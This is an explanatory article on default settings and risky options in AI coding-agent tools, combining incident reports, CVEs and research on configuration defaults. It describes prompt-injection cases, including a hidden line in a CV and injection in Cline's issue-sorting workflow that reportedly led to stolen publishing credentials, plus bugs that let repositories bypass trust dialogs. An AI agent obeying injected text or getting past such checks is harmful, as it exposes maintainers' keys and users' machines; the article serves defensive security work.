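# Permissive defaults and risky configuration options in AI agent tools

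## How AI agent tools are configured

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions, such as editing files or running commands. Software developers use agents to write and review code, repair failing tests and sort incoming bug reports. To do these jobs, an agent needs access to resources such as a folder of source code, a command line, a key to another service or a network connection. The tool that runs the agent has settings that control how much access the agent gets and when it must stop and ask a person. Each setting has a default value, which applies until somebody changes it.

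### Where the settings live

Developers use agents through four kinds of tool. The most familiar is the editor or command-line tool, which runs on the developer's computer, alongside their files and logins. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, is one example; it works in a terminal, in code editors and as a desktop app. Because the developer is present, the tool can show an approval prompt, a question the user answers before the agent acts.

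An automated workflow, also called a CI (continuous integration) workflow, is a script that a code-hosting service such as GitHub runs when an event occurs. One such event is the opening of an issue, a bug report or request that any account holder can file on most public projects. An agent in a workflow runs in headless mode, with no user present to answer prompts, on a temporary machine called a runner. According to Microsoft, a runner may hold cloud credentials, tokens for publishing packages and keys to other companies' services, as well as the code. A maintainer can add an agent to a workflow by calling a ready-made component, which GitHub calls an action. In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) collected 13,392 workflows of this sort from 10,792 repositories.

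An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. The user declares the server in a configuration file. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this declaration can name a software package for the agent tool to run, so adding a server can mean running a stranger's program as well as giving the agent new abilities. The paper groups these declarations with written instructions, reusable skills and hooks (commands that run at fixed moments in a session) as parts of a wider layer of configuration around the model. Much of that configuration is distributed in repositories.

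The last kind is the framework, a code library that developers use to build their own agents. With a framework, the permissions are part of the program. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes modes and rules for what an agent built with its framework, the Claude Agent SDK, may do automatically. It also describes a function that the developer writes to handle every other request while the agent runs.

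One deployment often contains several layers of configuration. Microsoft explains that Anthropic's GitHub action is a wrapper around the Claude Agent SDK, and that the action reads the event, builds the prompt, connects the MCP servers and sets the framework's tool permissions. A maintainer who adds the action to a workflow therefore takes on choices made in the workflow file, the action and the framework, but has probably looked closely only at the workflow file.

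### Which setting wins

Even a single tool can read the same setting from several places, so it needs a rule for resolving conflicts. Claude Code is used as the example here because Anthropic documents its rule in detail. As of October 2026, Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* lists five sources of settings from highest to lowest precedence.

| Source | Who sets it | Where it applies |
| :- | :- | :- |
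| Managed settings | An organisation's administrator | Every machine or account the organisation covers |
| Command line | The user, on starting the tool | That session only |
| Project local file | The user | One project, for that user only |
| Shared project file | Whoever maintains the project | Everyone who works in that project's folder |
| User file | The user | All of that user's projects on the machine |

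If two sources give different values for one setting, Claude Code uses the value from the higher row. Project settings are configuration files stored inside a repository, so anyone who copies the repository also gets its settings. These override the preferences a person has chosen for all their own work, but a developer can override them in turn in the project local file. Managed values mostly can't be overridden, although for a few security settings Anthropic allows a stricter value from a lower row to apply.

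Permissions are stored as lists, which work differently. Claude Code combines the permission rules from every file, then checks deny rules first, rules that require asking the user second, and allow rules last. According to Anthropic, the first matching rule applies, however specific the others are. Suppose a developer's user file denies pushing code to a server, while the project's shared file allows every command of the same version-control program. The push is blocked even though the project file ranks higher, because a deny rule from any file overrides an allow rule from any other. A drawback of combining rules is that, once the developer has told the tool to trust the folder, allow rules written by others can be added to the developer's own. An administrator can prevent this by having the tool apply only the organisation's rules.

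The ranking does not fully determine which settings apply. Environment variables, which a user sets in the operating system, override some settings but not others. A cloud session runs on a fresh copy of the repository and never reads the user's personal files, so any restrictions kept there do not apply. In an interactive session, Claude Code shows an error when it cannot read a settings file. In headless mode, it skips the file without showing a dialog, unless the file is a managed one, according to Anthropic. Any deny rules in a skipped file do not apply.

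Settings also differ from instructions. If a team writes in its project notes that the agent must never touch the billing code, the model will usually try to comply. But the notes don't change Claude Code's permission rules, which the tool enforces regardless of what the model attempts.

### Defaults, chosen options, copied examples and bugs

A permissive default is a shipped setting that allows more than most users need. A risky option, which programmers call a "footgun", is one that users can easily set in a way that harms themselves. Both can create an exposure, which is a condition that would let an outsider cause harm, whether or not anyone has done so. A setting in a file shows only what someone declared, and the running system may behave differently.

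Outsiders usually attack agents through prompt injection, which is text in material an agent reads that the agent wrongly treats as instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs and reads one containing a hidden line asking for approval. Databases long had a similar-looking weakness, in which text from a web form could run as a database command, but programmers can prevent this by keeping commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text it is given, and David C thinks a complete fix may never come. He would still train models to resist, but he puts more weight on ordinary software that limits what the system can do, which makes an agent's settings important.

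An exposure can come from a default left unchanged, an option someone set, an example file someone copied or a bug in the software. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026), by a researcher at the security company GMO Flatt Security, documents that Anthropic's GitHub action had all four within a few months.

By default, Anthropic's action used a token that could read and write the repository's code, issues and workflow files, though a maintainer could supply a different one. Normally only people with write access to the repository could start the agent. A maintainer could open it to everybody, an option that Anthropic's own security notes marked as risky. Anthropic then published an example workflow for sorting issues with that option switched on, and many projects copied it. Their maintainers had technically set the option, but it is hard to say they had decided to. Example files can therefore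 work as defaults. Anthropic's current setup guide tells users to copy a different file, which Anthropic calls "a working workflow, not just an example", into their repository.

The bug was in the caller check, which tests who triggered the workflow. It let through automated accounts that had no write access. RyotaK reported this on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later. In April, Microsoft reported a separate bug. The isolation that kept secrets from the agent's shell commands did not cover its file-reading tool. Maintainers could not have found either bug by reading the workflow file.

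Who can remove an exposure depends on where it came from. A vendor can fix a bug with an update, and it can change a default for everyone who hasn't overridden it, as Anthropic did when it turned off a publicly visible summary of each run. An option set by a maintainer stays in place until the maintainer changes it, and correcting a published example doesn't correct copies of it. The record of harm also differs by origin. The Hacker News (2026) found no public sign that anyone had used the caller-check bug to poison Anthropic's action, but attackers did exploit variants of the open-to-everybody setting before RyotaK published.

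An older scheme from the US standards agency NIST uses slightly different categories. In *The Common Configuration Scoring System (CCSS)*, Scarfone and Mell (2010) separate software flaws, which benefit nobody, from security configuration issues, where a setting weakens security without affecting anything else, and from feature misuse, where someone can abuse the trust that a useful function depends on. Opening an agent to strangers looks most like feature misuse, because a public project cannot sort its issues automatically without it. Scarfone and Mell also warn against assuming that the strictest value is always right. Locking an account after one wrong password gives the best protection against guessing, but it also lets anyone lock other people out.

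### Five questions to ask of a configuration

Product names and settings change quickly. These questions apply to all four kinds of tool:

1. Who can start the agent?
2. Whose text does it read?
3. What may it do without asking?
4. Which credentials and networks can it reach?
5. Where does its output go?

Wang and colleagues judge actions on four similar properties: what the agent can do, whether outside text can enter its prompt, who may invoke it and whether later steps use its output. Only 21 of the 1,033 actions they examined had a setting for who may invoke the agent. Credentials need to be assessed separately. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) observes that a valid credential may give access to a system without settling which actions its holder is authorised to take. Conversely, an agent that may only read files can still obtain a publishing key if one of those files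 contains it.

Configuration choices matter in combination. The *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, says the danger arises when untrusted users can trigger an AI workflow that also holds secrets or a token with write permission. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a rule of thumb for such combinations. In the version Microsoft recommends for workflows, an agent should never be able to do all three of these things at once: process untrusted input, access secrets or sensitive systems, and make changes or communicate externally.

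### One labelling agent, configured twice

In a hypothetical example, a small public project that maintains a library for drawing maps receives more issues than its volunteers can sort. They want an agent to read each new issue and attach a label such as "bug" or "documentation". Two possible setups use the same model, the same action and the same written task, which lists seven permitted labels.

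| Question | Loose configuration | Strict configuration |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Who can start it? | Anyone with an account, by opening an issue | Anyone with an account, by opening an issue |
| Whose text does it read? | The issue's author, later commenters and the authors of any linked page | The issue's author |
| What may it do without asking? | Run commands, edit files, change any issue | Read the issue and propose a label |
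| What can it reach? | A token that can change the code, the key for publishing the library, the model provider's key, the whole internet | A token that can only read issues, the model provider's key, and no network beyond GitHub and that provider |
| Where does its output go? | Public comments, a public log, the code itself | One label, which a separate step checks against the list of seven before attaching it |

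In both versions, strangers can start the agent and supply its text, because its job requires it. The versions differ in how much damage a successful prompt injection can cause. David C advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. In the strict version, the likely damage is a wrong label, which a volunteer can correct in seconds. In the loose version, an attacker could alter the library or publish a false release to everyone who uses it. The written task restricts the agent to seven labels in both versions, but only the strict version has software that enforces the restriction.

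The strict version resembles an issue-sorting agent in real use, described in *Meet the Workflows* (2026) by GitHub Next, a research team at GitHub. That agent has read-only permission on issues and a fixed list of seven labels. It may also post a comment, which the invented version leaves out because free text can carry information that a label cannot. The checking step matters because later code may act on whatever the agent writes. Wang and colleagues describe a labelling workflow in the repository of OpenAI's coding agent Codex where a script does this, so a stranger who influences the agent can also influence what the script does.

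The nearest counterpart to the loose version is an incident at Cline, which makes a coding agent. According to the AI Incident Database, an unknown actor reportedly obtained publishing credentials by combining prompt injection in Cline's issue-sorting workflow with a weakness elsewhere in its build system. On 17 February 2026, someone used the credentials to release an unauthorised version of Cline's tool that installed another program on users' machines. Cline described that program as non-malicious and withdrew the release the same day.

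Sources disagree on whether even the strict version is acceptable. GitHub Next treats issue sorting on public projects as one of the rare cases where a maintainer might let an agent read everyone's submissions. RyotaK advises against letting people without write access use Claude Code's action, even with narrow permissions, because the model provider's key is worth stealing and he had by then reported around 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system. His objection is weaker when the limits are enforced outside the agent, as with a read-only token and a separate check on labels, because an attacker then gains little by bypassing the agent's own rules. It still applies to the key, which the agent can access in both configurations.

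## Why default settings matter: evidence from earlier software

Agent tools are only a few years old. Developers of operating systems, databases and web servers faced the same questions about defaults decades earlier, and researchers have answered some of them with measurements.

### Refuse unless someone has given permission

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed eight design principles for protecting information in computers. One of them, fail-safe defaults, says that a system should refuse every request unless someone has explicitly permitted it. The alternative is to allow everything and list the exceptions. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the principle with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't come in through and people inside may use only in an emergency.

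Saltzer and Schroeder argued that designers of a large system will always overlook something, and that people notice some mistakes sooner than others. If designers forget to grant a permission, the system turns away a legitimate user, who complains, and somebody may fix it within a few hours. If they forget to forbid something, everyone's work goes on as usual, so nobody has a reason to look, and the mistake can last until an attacker finds it.

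Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted protection to be so easy to use that people would routinely apply it correctly, a principle that can conflict with fail-safe defaults. They offered all eight of their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. A tool that refuses every request has a fail-safe default but is useless. Whether a strict default works in practice depends on how many people keep it, and on what the others do when it blocks something they want to do.

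### How strongly defaults influence choices

The best-known experiments on defaults concern everyday decisions, such as whether to join a pension plan or become an organ donor. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets with a combined sample of 73,675. Each dataset compared an opt-in version of a choice with an opt-out version, in which the option was already selected. Preselecting the option raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice, uptake was about 27 percentage points higher on average.

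The effect varies widely around the average. Preselection significantly raised uptake in 46 datasets, made no significant difference in ten and lowered it in two. Sampling error accounts for only about 2% of the variation. A check for publication bias suggested that, if anything, the literature was missing some of the larger effects. Defaults usually matter, but the average is a poor guide to how much a default will matter in a new setting.

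People may keep a default because they take it as a recommendation, because they see it as something they already have, or because changing it takes effort. Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained raters judge how strongly each study's design involved these reasons. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like a recommendation or like something people already had. Effort made no detectable difference, but the researchers caution that the studies hardly varied it. Real institutions do vary it, as Chile did when it replaced a tick box for opting out of organ donation with a notarised statement.

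The gap between opt-in and opt-out rates can also be misleading. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes an experiment in which 82% of participants agreed to donate when donating was the default, 42% when it was not, and 79% when they had to choose with nothing preselected. Nearly all of the gap therefore came from the default of not donating, which went against what most people chose when asked. By the same reasoning, a permissive default in software does the most harm where most users would refuse the permission if asked. The article adds that recent research has found smaller and less consistent default effects than the early studies did.

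### Do professionals keep defaults too?

Jachimowicz and colleagues sorted their studies into consumer, environmental and health decisions, and found the strongest default effects in consumer choices. They speculate that people hold weaker preferences about purchases. Defaults could affect developers setting up a tool more or less strongly than they affect shoppers.

Defaults may influence developers less than consumers, because experienced engineers tend not to treat a vendor's choices as good advice. For *Investigating System Operators' Perspective on Security Misconfigurations* (2018), Dietrich, Krombholz and colleagues asked system operators whether they trusted all their tools. On a scale from −2 to +2, those in their first year of work averaged 0.4, and those with more than 20 years' experience averaged about −1. But developers may never learn that a setting exists, unlike consumers,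 who at least see the box on the form.

The best direct evidence comes from *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2015), which examined the settings of every customer running one version of a commercial storage system. There were many thousands of them, mostly companies with professional administrators. Of the system's 412 options, 25 had been changed by more than half of the customers, 223 by fewer than 1%, and 96 by nobody. Configuration files collected from users of the Apache web server and the MySQL database followed the same pattern.

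Some users keep defaults that are wrong for them. Xu and colleagues examined problems that users had reported, including 332 configuration errors for which the user's settings were available. Of these errors, 137 (41%) arose because the user had wrongly kept a default. The share ranged from 17.5% for Apache to 53.3% for MySQL. It was 45.4% for the storage system, so professional experience did not prevent the mistake. In one case, users of the data-processing system Hadoop lost data when their machines restarted because they had kept a default that stored it in a temporary folder.

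Support records capture errors that came to light because something went wrong. A permissive security setting usually disrupts nobody's work, so these records probably undercount it. Automatic checks can also miss it if they look only for invalid values. *An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems* covers 546 misconfigurations and reports that between 38.1% and 53.7% of mistaken option values clearly broke a format or rule. Many of the others would have passed such a check, as would a rule that lets an agent run any command.

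Xu and colleagues also traced how programs come to have so many options. When Hadoop's developers could not settle on a good value for one option, somebody proposed "making it configurable". The researchers searched the project's mailing list and asked 15 users, and found nobody who had ever set it. Hadoop's storage system gained nearly 14 options with each release and lost fewer than two. A vendor that adds an option because it can't decide on a value still has to choose a default, and most users will keep it.

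### What operators report about their own mistakes

Dietrich and colleagues began with six online interviews and then surveyed 221 current and former operators, most of them in Europe. Of these, 170 (77%) said they had misconfigured something in a way that affected security, and 68 (31%) said that at least one such mistake had led to a security incident. When the survey listed specific mistakes, such as late updates or faulty firewall rules, 196 (89%) said they had made at least one of them.

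When asked what caused the mistakes they had encountered, operators named the use of defaults more often than any other feature of the systems themselves. The interviewees had rarely mentioned it, perhaps because operators see using defaults as a personal failing. Survey respondents also cited other causes, including a lack of knowledge (about 79%), one person having sole responsibility (77%) and weak quality assurance (73%). These figures reflect operators' impressions and don't show how much each cause contributed.

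The causes also overlap. One interviewee said that with a new system, "getting it working is usually more important" than finding out which settings to change. An operator who works alone, in a hurry and without much knowledge of the product is most likely to keep its defaults. A better default can protect that operator even without training or a second reviewer.

### Copied answers and shared templates

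Operators who do change a setting often copy someone else's choice. Another of Dietrich's interviewees described tutorials that tell readers to open their files to every user of a machine. He said an experienced operator would never do that, and added, "But it's written on the Internet." In *Multiview*, Shen, Shan and Zhou (2023) describe a forum thread in which someone asked why an Apache server was refusing access. The answer with the most votes was to turn off the server's access control completely.

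Customers' settings also show signs of copying. Xu and colleagues looked at the storage system's numeric options, many of which accept a huge range of values. For 47.4% of these numeric options, the customers who had changed the value had used no more than five different values between them. Xu and colleagues think one reason is that user communities share templates.

Templates can spread safe settings as easily as risky ones. Vendors write many of the examples that people copy, as Anthropic did with its issue-sorting workflow, so they should review those files as strictly as the product's defaults.

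### Open databases and public storage

MongoDB is a database program that many developers install themselves. For years it required no password unless the operator turned authentication on. In early 2015, according to Dietrich and colleagues, anyone on the internet could retrieve data from more than 40,000 MongoDB databases that had no authentication. One contained millions of Mexican voters' records.

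A database without a password does little harm on a developer's laptop, where only programs on the same machine can connect. The same configuration exposes the database when it runs on a server that accepts connections from anywhere. In version 3.6, released in 2017, MongoDB began accepting connections only from its own machine unless the operator chose otherwise, but the password check stayed off by default. The change protected people who never touched the settings and barely inconvenienced developers working on laptops. An operator who needed remote access could still enable it and forget to turn on the password check.

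A single count from 2015 can't show how much the change helped. The main alternative is to warn operators and leave the default alone, and experience with other databases hints at how well that works. Dietrich and colleagues note that large warning campaigns have substantially reduced some kinds of misconfigured system on the internet. But earlier research found only a temporary improvement for Redis and memcached, two other data stores that people often left open. One likely reason is that a warning reaches the people who have already installed the software, while the next person to install it gets the old default.

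By contrast, Amazon S3, a cloud service that stores files in containers called buckets, made new buckets private from the beginning. Data leaked when customers made buckets public that should have stayed private. *From Paranoia to Compliance* (Busch, Klostermeyer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 breach at Cosmolog Kozmetik, where incorrectly configured S3 buckets exposed the information of about 567,000 people. Cloud vendors make such mistakes too. In 2022, Microsoft misconfigured a store on its own cloud and exposed data from more than 65,000 companies.

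Amazon introduced a block on public access to S3 buckets in 2018 and turned it on by default for all new buckets in April 2023. The block overrides any other setting that would make the contents public. A customer who wants a new bucket to be public now has to remove the block and then grant access, so one careless change no longer exposes the data. Existing buckets kept their old settings. To measure the benefit, a researcher would have to count new and old buckets separately and distinguish accidental exposure from deliberate publishing, since many public websites keep their files in S3.

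Cloud permissions are still hard to get right. *Mapping the Cloud* (2026) analysed about 251,900 security and privacy posts from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow and found both technical problems and human ones, including poor documentation. In a post on cloud configuration problems, the Internet Society names authentication and access control as the most common difficulty across nearly every use of the cloud. Forum posts show where people have trouble, but only a comparison of two defaults could show which one would have prevented it.

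### When a strict default backfires

A strict default will sometimes block legitimate work. Someone then has to loosen a setting, often under time pressure, and may loosen it much further than the job needs. The result could be worse than if the vendor had chosen a moderate default.

*How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017), led by Xu, found that administrators often grant too much access when they try to clear an error. Many work by trial and error, which the study attributes largely to error messages that don't explain why access was denied. Busch and colleagues report that the study covered 486 real cases, and Shen and colleagues report that 38.1% of those cases introduced a security misconfiguration.

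In a simplified version of a case that Shen and colleagues discuss, a student volunteer needs to read one year's applications on a university web server, but the server allows only staff into the applications folder. The administrator can write a new rule for that year's folder, let her read the applications from every year, or add her to the staff group, which gives her access to everything else that staff can see. Writing the new rule takes the most work. All three options fix the access error, so the administrator gets no sign of having granted too much, and the volunteer is unlikely to complain about having extra access.

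A rough calculation gives a sense of how much this weakens the case for strict defaults. Suppose 1,000 teams install a tool with a strict default, and it blocks legitimate work for 200 of them. If 38.1% of those 200 grant too much access, about 76 teams end up exposed. With a permissive default, all 1,000 would start out exposed, and more than 920 would have to tighten the setting on their own initiative for fewer teams to end up exposed. Even if the strict default blocked legitimate work for every team, about 381 would end up exposed, and the permissive default would be safer only if more than 619 teams tightened it. In the storage system that Xu and colleagues studied, very few options were changed by such a large share of customers.

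The calculation favors strict defaults by counting every exposure as equal. A team that turns off all access control in frustration may be worse off than one that kept a moderately loose default. The 38.1% rate also may not hold generally, since the cases came partly from forums, where people post when they are stuck. The objection still applies where a strict default blocks ordinary work and users can only continue by switching the protection off.

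People grant less access when they can see a narrower fix. Shen and colleagues built a tool, Multiview, that diagnoses refused requests in a copy of the system. It switches off access checks one at a time and retries the request to find which rule caused the refusal. It then tries different ways of relaxing that rule, keeps the ones that grant the least access, and shows what else each would allow. The researchers gave five real problems to 20 people, 11 professionals and nine graduate students. With the tool, the share of insecure fixes fell from 44.0% to 2.0%, and diagnosis took 62% less time.

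The trial was small, and the tool's own developers ran it. Multiview also failed to diagnose 23 of 112 real cases, and each program needs some adaptation before the tool works with it. Still, the fall from 44% to 2% is unlikely to be due to chance, and it happened without loosening the defaults. Better information after a refusal removed most of the harm that the objection predicts.

### Criteria for a good default

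A good default is safe if users never change it, can be relaxed narrowly, makes it visible when it has been relaxed, and adds little effort to the common task. A reviewer can apply these four criteria to any setting in an agent tool.

A reviewer can judge whether a default is safe to ignore by imagining a user who never opens the settings file, which describes nearly everyone for most options. It also helps to review defaults together, because one setting can make another more dangerous. MongoDB's missing password, for example, mattered far more on an open network. Similarly, an agent's permission to run any command is much more dangerous when the agent has access to a publishing key than when it works in an empty test folder.

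Some settings have no value that is safe and useful for everyone. For these, the tool can ask the user to choose, as in the donation experiment where nothing was preselected. Google's *Configuration Design and Best Practices* describes all configuration as an interface that asks users questions. Each question takes some of the user's attention, so a vendor should reserve questions for choices that depend on facts only the user knows, such as which repository an agent may change.

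Users should be able to relax a default for one need without opening anything else. Suppose an agent has no network access and a developer needs it to read one documentation site. If the only alternative is access to the whole internet, the developer will probably choose that. The tool should let them add a single site, and the best place to offer this is the message that reports the refusal. Finer control adds options, though, and too many options hide the important ones. Xu and colleagues think that five choices are enough for most settings that offer a list, and that vendors should move specialist options to a separate manual.

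Relaxed settings need to be visible because nobody complains about having too much access. The operators whom Dietrich and colleagues interviewed had discovered misconfigurations through an incident, by accident or in an audit. An agent tool can reveal relaxed settings earlier by listing them all when it starts, along with who changed each one and when. It could also let a relaxation expire, since people often loosen a setting just for one afternoon's work. The tool should also explain what each setting protects. Busch and colleagues, who studied 316 forum posts about securing systems, found that operators sometimes apply protective measures to satisfy a regulation without understanding what the measures do.

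The last criterion is that the common task should take little effort under the default settings. The less effort it takes, the fewer users need to relax the settings and risk granting too much access. The strict version of the issue-labelling agent would meet this criterion as a default, because it already permits the one job that every user needs. Frequent approval prompts are also a drawback, since users who see too many may stop reading them.

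Vendors can check this criterion by counting how many users override each default. If most users loosen the same setting, it is too strict for the common task, and the vendor should look for a narrower permission that meets their need. A low count is harder to interpret, because people also keep defaults that are bad for them.

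## Deciding what a project's own files may run

Developers often copy a repository just to read it, perhaps to see how a library works or to follow a tutorial. The copy includes the project's settings, some of which specify programs for the editor or agent tool to start. Each vendor has to decide whether its tool starts those programs as soon as the developer opens the folder or only after the developer agrees.

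### What can start when a folder opens

A task is a command that a project saves for routine work, such as compiling the code. In editors built on Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code), a project can set a task to run as soon as someone opens the folder. A language server is a program that checks code for errors and suggests completions. Project settings can choose which program to run as the language server, and the editor may start it when the developer opens a file in the matching language. An agent tool may also run the project's hooks, and it usually starts the project's MCP servers at the beginning of a session.

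Teams rely on all of these features, but each program runs with the developer's own privileges. A helper program that starts this way can read login keys, cloud credentials, command history and the source code of other projects, according to Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*. The program can start before the model has read anything, so it needs no prompt injection, and training the model to resist manipulation does not stop it.

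A setting can also cause harm without starting a program. It might approve an agent's actions in advance, or send the tool's requests to a different address along with the user's key.

### How workspace trust works

Workspace trust is a check that holds back a project's settings and programs until the user says the project is trusted. VS Code has such a check, and Microsoft's *Workspace Trust* advises users who are in doubt to leave a folder restricted. Other tools differ in detail, but the usual sequence is:

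1. The tool looks for the folder on a list of folders that the user has already trusted. It keeps this list outside the repository, so a project can't add itself.
2. If the folder isn't on the list, the tool treats it as restricted. It ignores the project's settings and starts none of the project's programs.
3. The tool asks whether the user trusts the folder.
4. If the user accepts, the tool records the answer, applies the settings and starts the programs.
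5. If the user declines, the restrictions stay in place. In Theia IDE, a code editor whose check follows the VS Code model, the user can still browse and read everything.

The check fails if the tool acts on any of the project's settings before the user answers. Several of the Claude Code bugs described below happened this way.

Several tools offer to trust the parent folder, which includes every project inside it and any that the developer adds later. A developer who keeps all repositories in one folder and trusts that folder has in effect turned off the trust check. Zed, a code editor, records trust by folder path, so a project's folder stays trusted even if an attacker later takes over the project and adds a harmful task in an update.

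### Cursor leaves the check off

Cursor, an AI code editor built on VS Code, includes VS Code's trust feature, but as of September 2026 Cursor's *Agent Security* describes the feature as off by default. A developer who keeps the default settings can open a stranger's repository without being asked whether to trust it.

People have been raising the risk of project files running programs in Cursor since November 2023, when someone opened a GitHub issue about it. A maintainer replied that workspace trust was off by default and that users could turn it on, according to *Cursor's Magic Comes with a Catch* by the security company Imperva. In 2024, Imperva showed that a project's settings could name the program Cursor uses to check PHP code, and that merely viewing a PHP file in Cursor would run that program. Imperva contacted Cursor but had received no reply by the time it published.

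Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* (September 2025) described an even simpler route. Cursor would run a task marked to run on folder open without prompting, so the developer didn't need to view a particular file. VS Code blocks the same task until the user grants trust. Cursor responded that users could enable workspace trust themselves and that it would soon publish updated security guidance.

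By October 2025, Cursor justified the default in its documentation by saying that restricted mode "breaks AI and other features our users typically use Cursor for". It recommended opening untrusted repositories in a basic text editor. A copy of the documentation dated 26 June 2026 on Tech Dev Notes, a site that archives software documentation, has the same default and a shorter version of the reason. Cursor has kept this default for almost three years, though it now explains it more fully.

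The reason is partly persuasive. People install Cursor for its AI features, and if those stopped working in every new folder, many users would grant trust immediately to get them back. At least one other vendor, Snowflake, accepts that drawback. A preview feature of its CoCo Desktop tool blocks chat in untrusted folders, along with the project's hooks and MCP servers.

But an AI tool can restrict a project without switching off the AI. IBM's *Workspace trust* describes a coding agent called Bob that, in an untrusted folder, ignores the project's settings and MCP servers and asks before running any tool. Cursor's reason therefore applies to its current restricted mode, and a narrower mode could avoid the problem.

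Cursor could also change one setting at a time. Oasis Security suggests that users consider turning off automatic tasks, and a vendor could make that the default without changing any AI feature. This would have stopped the Oasis demonstration but not Imperva's, which used a different setting.

Cursor's agent must get approval before editing configuration files such as the workspace settings, but Cursor applies the same settings without approval when they arrive in a copied repository. The advice to use a text editor is sound, but it only helps developers who have read the security page and already suspect the repository. Neither Imperva nor Oasis described a real attack through the default, so the published evidence shows only an exposure.

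### Zed turned the check on

Zed used to start a project's programs automatically too. Swanson (2025), in *Zed Moves Toward Secure-by-Default*, credits the change to two reports from Aaron Portnoy of the security company Mindgard. Portnoy found that a project's settings could start an MCP server as soon as the developer opened the project. They could also replace a language server with a program the project's author chose, which ran when the developer opened a matching file.

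Zed responded by opening every new folder in restricted mode, starting with a preview release on 17 December 2025. Clicking the "restricted" warning in the title bar lets the user trust that folder, trust everything in its parent folder, or keep the restrictions. Zed saves this choice separately for local and remote machines, so trusting a local project doesn't also trust a folder with the same path on a server.

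When first released, Zed's restricted mode blocked project settings, language servers and MCP servers. Zed's current documentation also lists tasks, debugging configurations and automatic task hooks. Restricted mode blocks even hooks that users have defined for all their projects, perhaps because a command that is harmless elsewhere could run something hostile in an untrusted folder. Helper programs the user has installed globally still start. The list doesn't include Zed's built-in agent, which suggests that Zed avoided the conflict Cursor describes by restricting what the project supplies.

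Swanson expects little friction, because developers trust most of the projects they work on and have to confirm this only once for each. For people who work in an isolated virtual machine, or only on their own code, Zed offers a setting that trusts every folder automatically. Zed doesn't save this automatic trust, so if developers later turn the setting off, Zed asks again about every folder they hadn't trusted by hand. This avoids a common problem with risky options, which often have lasting effects even after they are switched off.

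Zed and Cursor received similar reports and made opposite choices. Swanson argued that busy developers who have to search through settings to reach a safe configuration will often give up on security altogether, which is consistent with the evidence from older software. If many Zed users turned on automatic trust, that would suggest the new default prompts them too often.

### Four command-line tools compared

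Claude Code asks developers about trust when they start an interactive session in a new folder, but how well the prompt informs them is disputed. *TrustFall*, a May 2026 report by Utevsky for the security company Adversa AI, compared the dialog before and after version 2.1.

Claude Code's older dialog warned that the project's MCP configuration could run code. It offered three options: trust everything, trust the folder but leave its MCP servers off, or refuse. The newer dialog asks, "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and says that Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files in the folder. It doesn't mention MCP servers and no longer offers the option to leave them off.

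Utevsky tested Claude Code 2.1.129 with a repository that contained two small configuration files, one declaring an MCP server and the other approving it. Once the user accepted the trust dialog, Claude Code started the server without another prompt. The approval could cover all of the project's servers or only named ones. The project could also include allow rules that approved particular tools in advance, although those tools ran only if the model called them.

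Utevsky ran the same test on three other tools: Google's Gemini CLI, Cursor's command-line tool and GitHub's Copilot CLI. In all four, the project's servers started when the user accepted the dialog.

| Tool | Does the dialog mention MCP servers? | Does it list them? | Which answer is preselected? |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
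| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

Cursor's command-line tool shows a trust prompt, but its editor does not by default. In SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Agents Could Fuel Next Supply Chain Crisis*, Serge Malenkovich of Adversa said the problem was a convention shared across these tools rather than an issue with Claude Code.

Gemini CLI gives the user the most information. According to Google's *Trusted Folders*, its trust dialog lists the project's custom commands, hooks, skills and changes to the user's own settings, and flags dangerous changes, such as automatic approval of tools. But the same documentation describes the trust feature as off by default. Where that is the case, users see the dialog only if they enable the feature.

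A list of server names has limited value, since an attacker can call a server "linter" or "formatter". To judge a server, the developer needs to see the command that starts it. Mistral acknowledges a similar limit in its coding agent, Vibe, whose dialog lists the relevant files it found but doesn't analyse them. Mistral tells users to review those files as they would any other code in the repository.

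The experiments on defaults suggest that a dialog's preselected answer may matter as much as its wording, although they were about everyday decisions rather than security prompts. Utevsky compared the dialogs but did not measure how people respond to them.

### Bugs that let a project act too early

Anthropic does treat it as a vulnerability when a project can act before the user accepts the dialog. It has fixed at least three such bugs relevant to this dispute. Each has a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

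| Identifier | Published | What a project could do before the user agreed | Fixed in version |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| CVE-2025-59536 | 3 October 2025 | Run its own code | 1.0.111 |
| CVE-2026-21852 | 21 January 2026 | Redirect requests meant for Anthropic, which could reveal the user's API key | 2.0.65 |
| CVE-2026-33068 | 19 March 2026 | Suppress the trust dialog and start the session in a permissive mode | 2.1.53 |

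Anthropic wrote the descriptions used in the public records. *CVE-2025-59536 Detail* (2025), from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), attributes the October problem to a bug in the startup dialog. In the January case, Claude Code read a server address from the project's settings and sent requests there before showing the prompt, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026). An assessment in MITRE's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026), made on the day of publication, recorded no exploitation.

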